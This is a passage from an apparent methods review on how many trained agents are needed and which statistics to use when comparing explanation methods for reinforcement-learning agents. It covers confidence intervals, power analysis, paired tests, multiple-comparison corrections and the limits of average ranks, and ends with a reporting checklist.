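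Later work gives a rough idea of how many runs are needed. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. Most studies used 3 to 10 runs, but a reliable comparison of median scores needed 50 to 100. *CRAX* (2026) tested robots with 20 seeds in eight environments. The 95% confidence interval extended about 40% either side of the average with three seeds and 22% with five. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time.

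Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting confidence intervals, calculated by resampling within each task. For an explanation benchmark with ten agents per game, a researcher would draw ten agents at random from each game's ten, allowing repeats, and recalculate the average gap between two methods. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. This doesn't work for the Atari comparison, because with one agent per game every draw would be the same and the interval would have no width.

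Resampling also works poorly with very few runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that its intervals are too narrow with three runs but good with ten. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared intervals from smaller samples with a reference of about 334,000 runs of each algorithm in each environment, and found that the intervals could need 50 to 100 runs to become reliable. Their standard is stricter because it requires the intervals for all algorithms to be right at the same time. They also found that similar algorithms need many more runs to tell apart, so no fixed number of runs is enough for every comparison.

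*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) therefore recommends a power analysis, which calculates how many runs would give a good chance of detecting a difference of a certain size. Here are the standard figures for an 80% chance at the 5% threshold when two explanation methods are tested on the same agents:

| Average lead, compared with how much it varies between agents | Agents needed |
|---|---|
| Equal to one standard deviation | 10 |
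| Half a standard deviation | 34 |
| A quarter of a standard deviation | 128 |

A researcher can estimate the variation from a small pilot. Training time depends heavily on the environment. Cart Pole agents train in minutes, while full-length Atari training takes roughly four days per agent on one graphics processor, based on figures from Agarwal and colleagues. Training ten agents for each of four games would take about 160 processor-days. Researchers could share this work by publishing sets of agents instead of single ones.

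### Comparing methods on the same agents

Explanation benchmarks have an advantage over comparisons of learning algorithms, because every method can explain exactly the same agents in the same states. Here is an invented example with five agents:

| Agent | Method A | Method B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
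| 5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Average | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

Comparing the two methods on each agent removes most of the variation, which comes from some agents being easier to explain than others. The gap of 0.3 then has a standard error of only 0.045, so it is nearly 7 standard errors from zero. If a researcher instead treats the two columns as unrelated groups, the standard error is 0.37 and the gap could easily be due to chance. Patterson and colleagues similarly point out that when learning algorithms are compared, two confidence intervals can overlap even when a paired test finds a clear difference.

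*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) applies this idea to training. It runs its variants with the same 50 seeds and averages the differences between runs that share a seed. In explanation research, Kim and colleagues compared FAX with simple rewriting on the same drafts. Their interval for the difference, 0.16 to 0.28, is fairly narrow, but all 41 scenarios involve the same three agents, so the interval doesn't show how much the difference would vary with newly trained agents.

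### Many comparisons produce some false winners

A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the methods were equally good. With a threshold of 0.05, about one in twenty comparisons between equally good methods will appear significant. The Atari study's seven variants form 21 pairs, so four games and four versions of the score give 336 possible comparisons. If all the variants were equally good, about 17 of these would still appear significant. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns of a similar risk when researchers choose which seeds to report.

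The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.00015. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/336, the second with 2 × 0.05/336, and so on. It then accepts every result up to the last one that falls below its limit. This aims to keep false findings to about 5% of the accepted results on average.

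Rachum and colleagues plan to use this method in EvalXRL to test whether some explanations make repairs worse, but six runs per combination of explanation method and fault may be too few. Four explanation methods and nine faults would give 36 combinations, so if only one were harmful, it would need a p-value below 0.05/36, or 0.0014. With six pairs of runs, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, one of the tests they suggest, can't give a one-sided p-value below 1/2⁶, or 0.016. Even if an explanation method made the repair worse in all six pairs, the result wouldn't be statistically significant unless at least 11 other combinations gave equally extreme results. Ten pairs would be enough to detect a single harmful combination. Rachum and colleagues will choose the final number of runs after a pilot, so they can still increase it.

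### What an average rank hides

Benchmarks often combine tasks by averaging each method's rank across them. These are the ranks of four of the seven Atari variants on the Q-value with black fill.

| Method | Pac-Man | Breakout | Frostbite | Space Invaders | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2.75 |
| LIME (Felzenszwalb) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| LIME (Quickshift) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
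| LIME (SLIC) | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |

The methods have almost equal averages but perform differently across agents. Occlusion Sensitivity ranks first for two of the agents but poorly for the Breakout agent, while LIME with Quickshift always ranks second or third. This is an interaction between method and task, similar to the interaction between method and fault that EvalXRL will test for. Ranks also don't show how far apart the scores are. In Space Invaders, Occlusion Sensitivity ranks fourth with a score of 1.01, only 0.10 below the top score of 1.11.

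In the Ms. Pac-Man study, which of two methods did better depended on the agent. The reward forecast beat the next-action sentence overall but did worse for the agent that tried to survive. A benchmark with more agents of that kind would rank the next-action sentence higher.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the ranking of learning algorithms also depends on the type of average used. They recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores, so a few extreme results can't dominate it. Like an average rank, it still combines tasks and can hide an interaction. Patterson and colleagues doubt that researchers should rank algorithms at all, and prefer experiments that show why one does better in certain conditions. For explanation methods, a table of results by task is a reasonable compromise. But with only one agent per game, even a clear interaction may be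 due to the agent rather than the game. For instance, LIME might not succeed in Breakout with a different agent.

### What a comparison should report

- The number of separately trained agents per task, and how much the results vary between them. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) follows a good rule here: it never counts prompts or sampled answers as extra training runs.
- The number of states, the number of episodes they come from, and how the researchers chose them.
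- The number of times each method with random steps explained the same state.
- In user studies, the number of people, answers per person and answers per question. In automated studies, the results from each evaluator.
- The difference between each pair of methods on the same agents and states, with a confidence interval that accounts for the variation between agents.
- The results for each task, shown before any average.
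- The number of comparisons, including unreported ones, and the correction for them.
- The time spent tuning each method. Patterson and colleagues show how an established algorithm with settings meant for another task can look far worse than a new one, then improve greatly after retuning.
- The score for every agent, state and method, so that others can redo the calculations.
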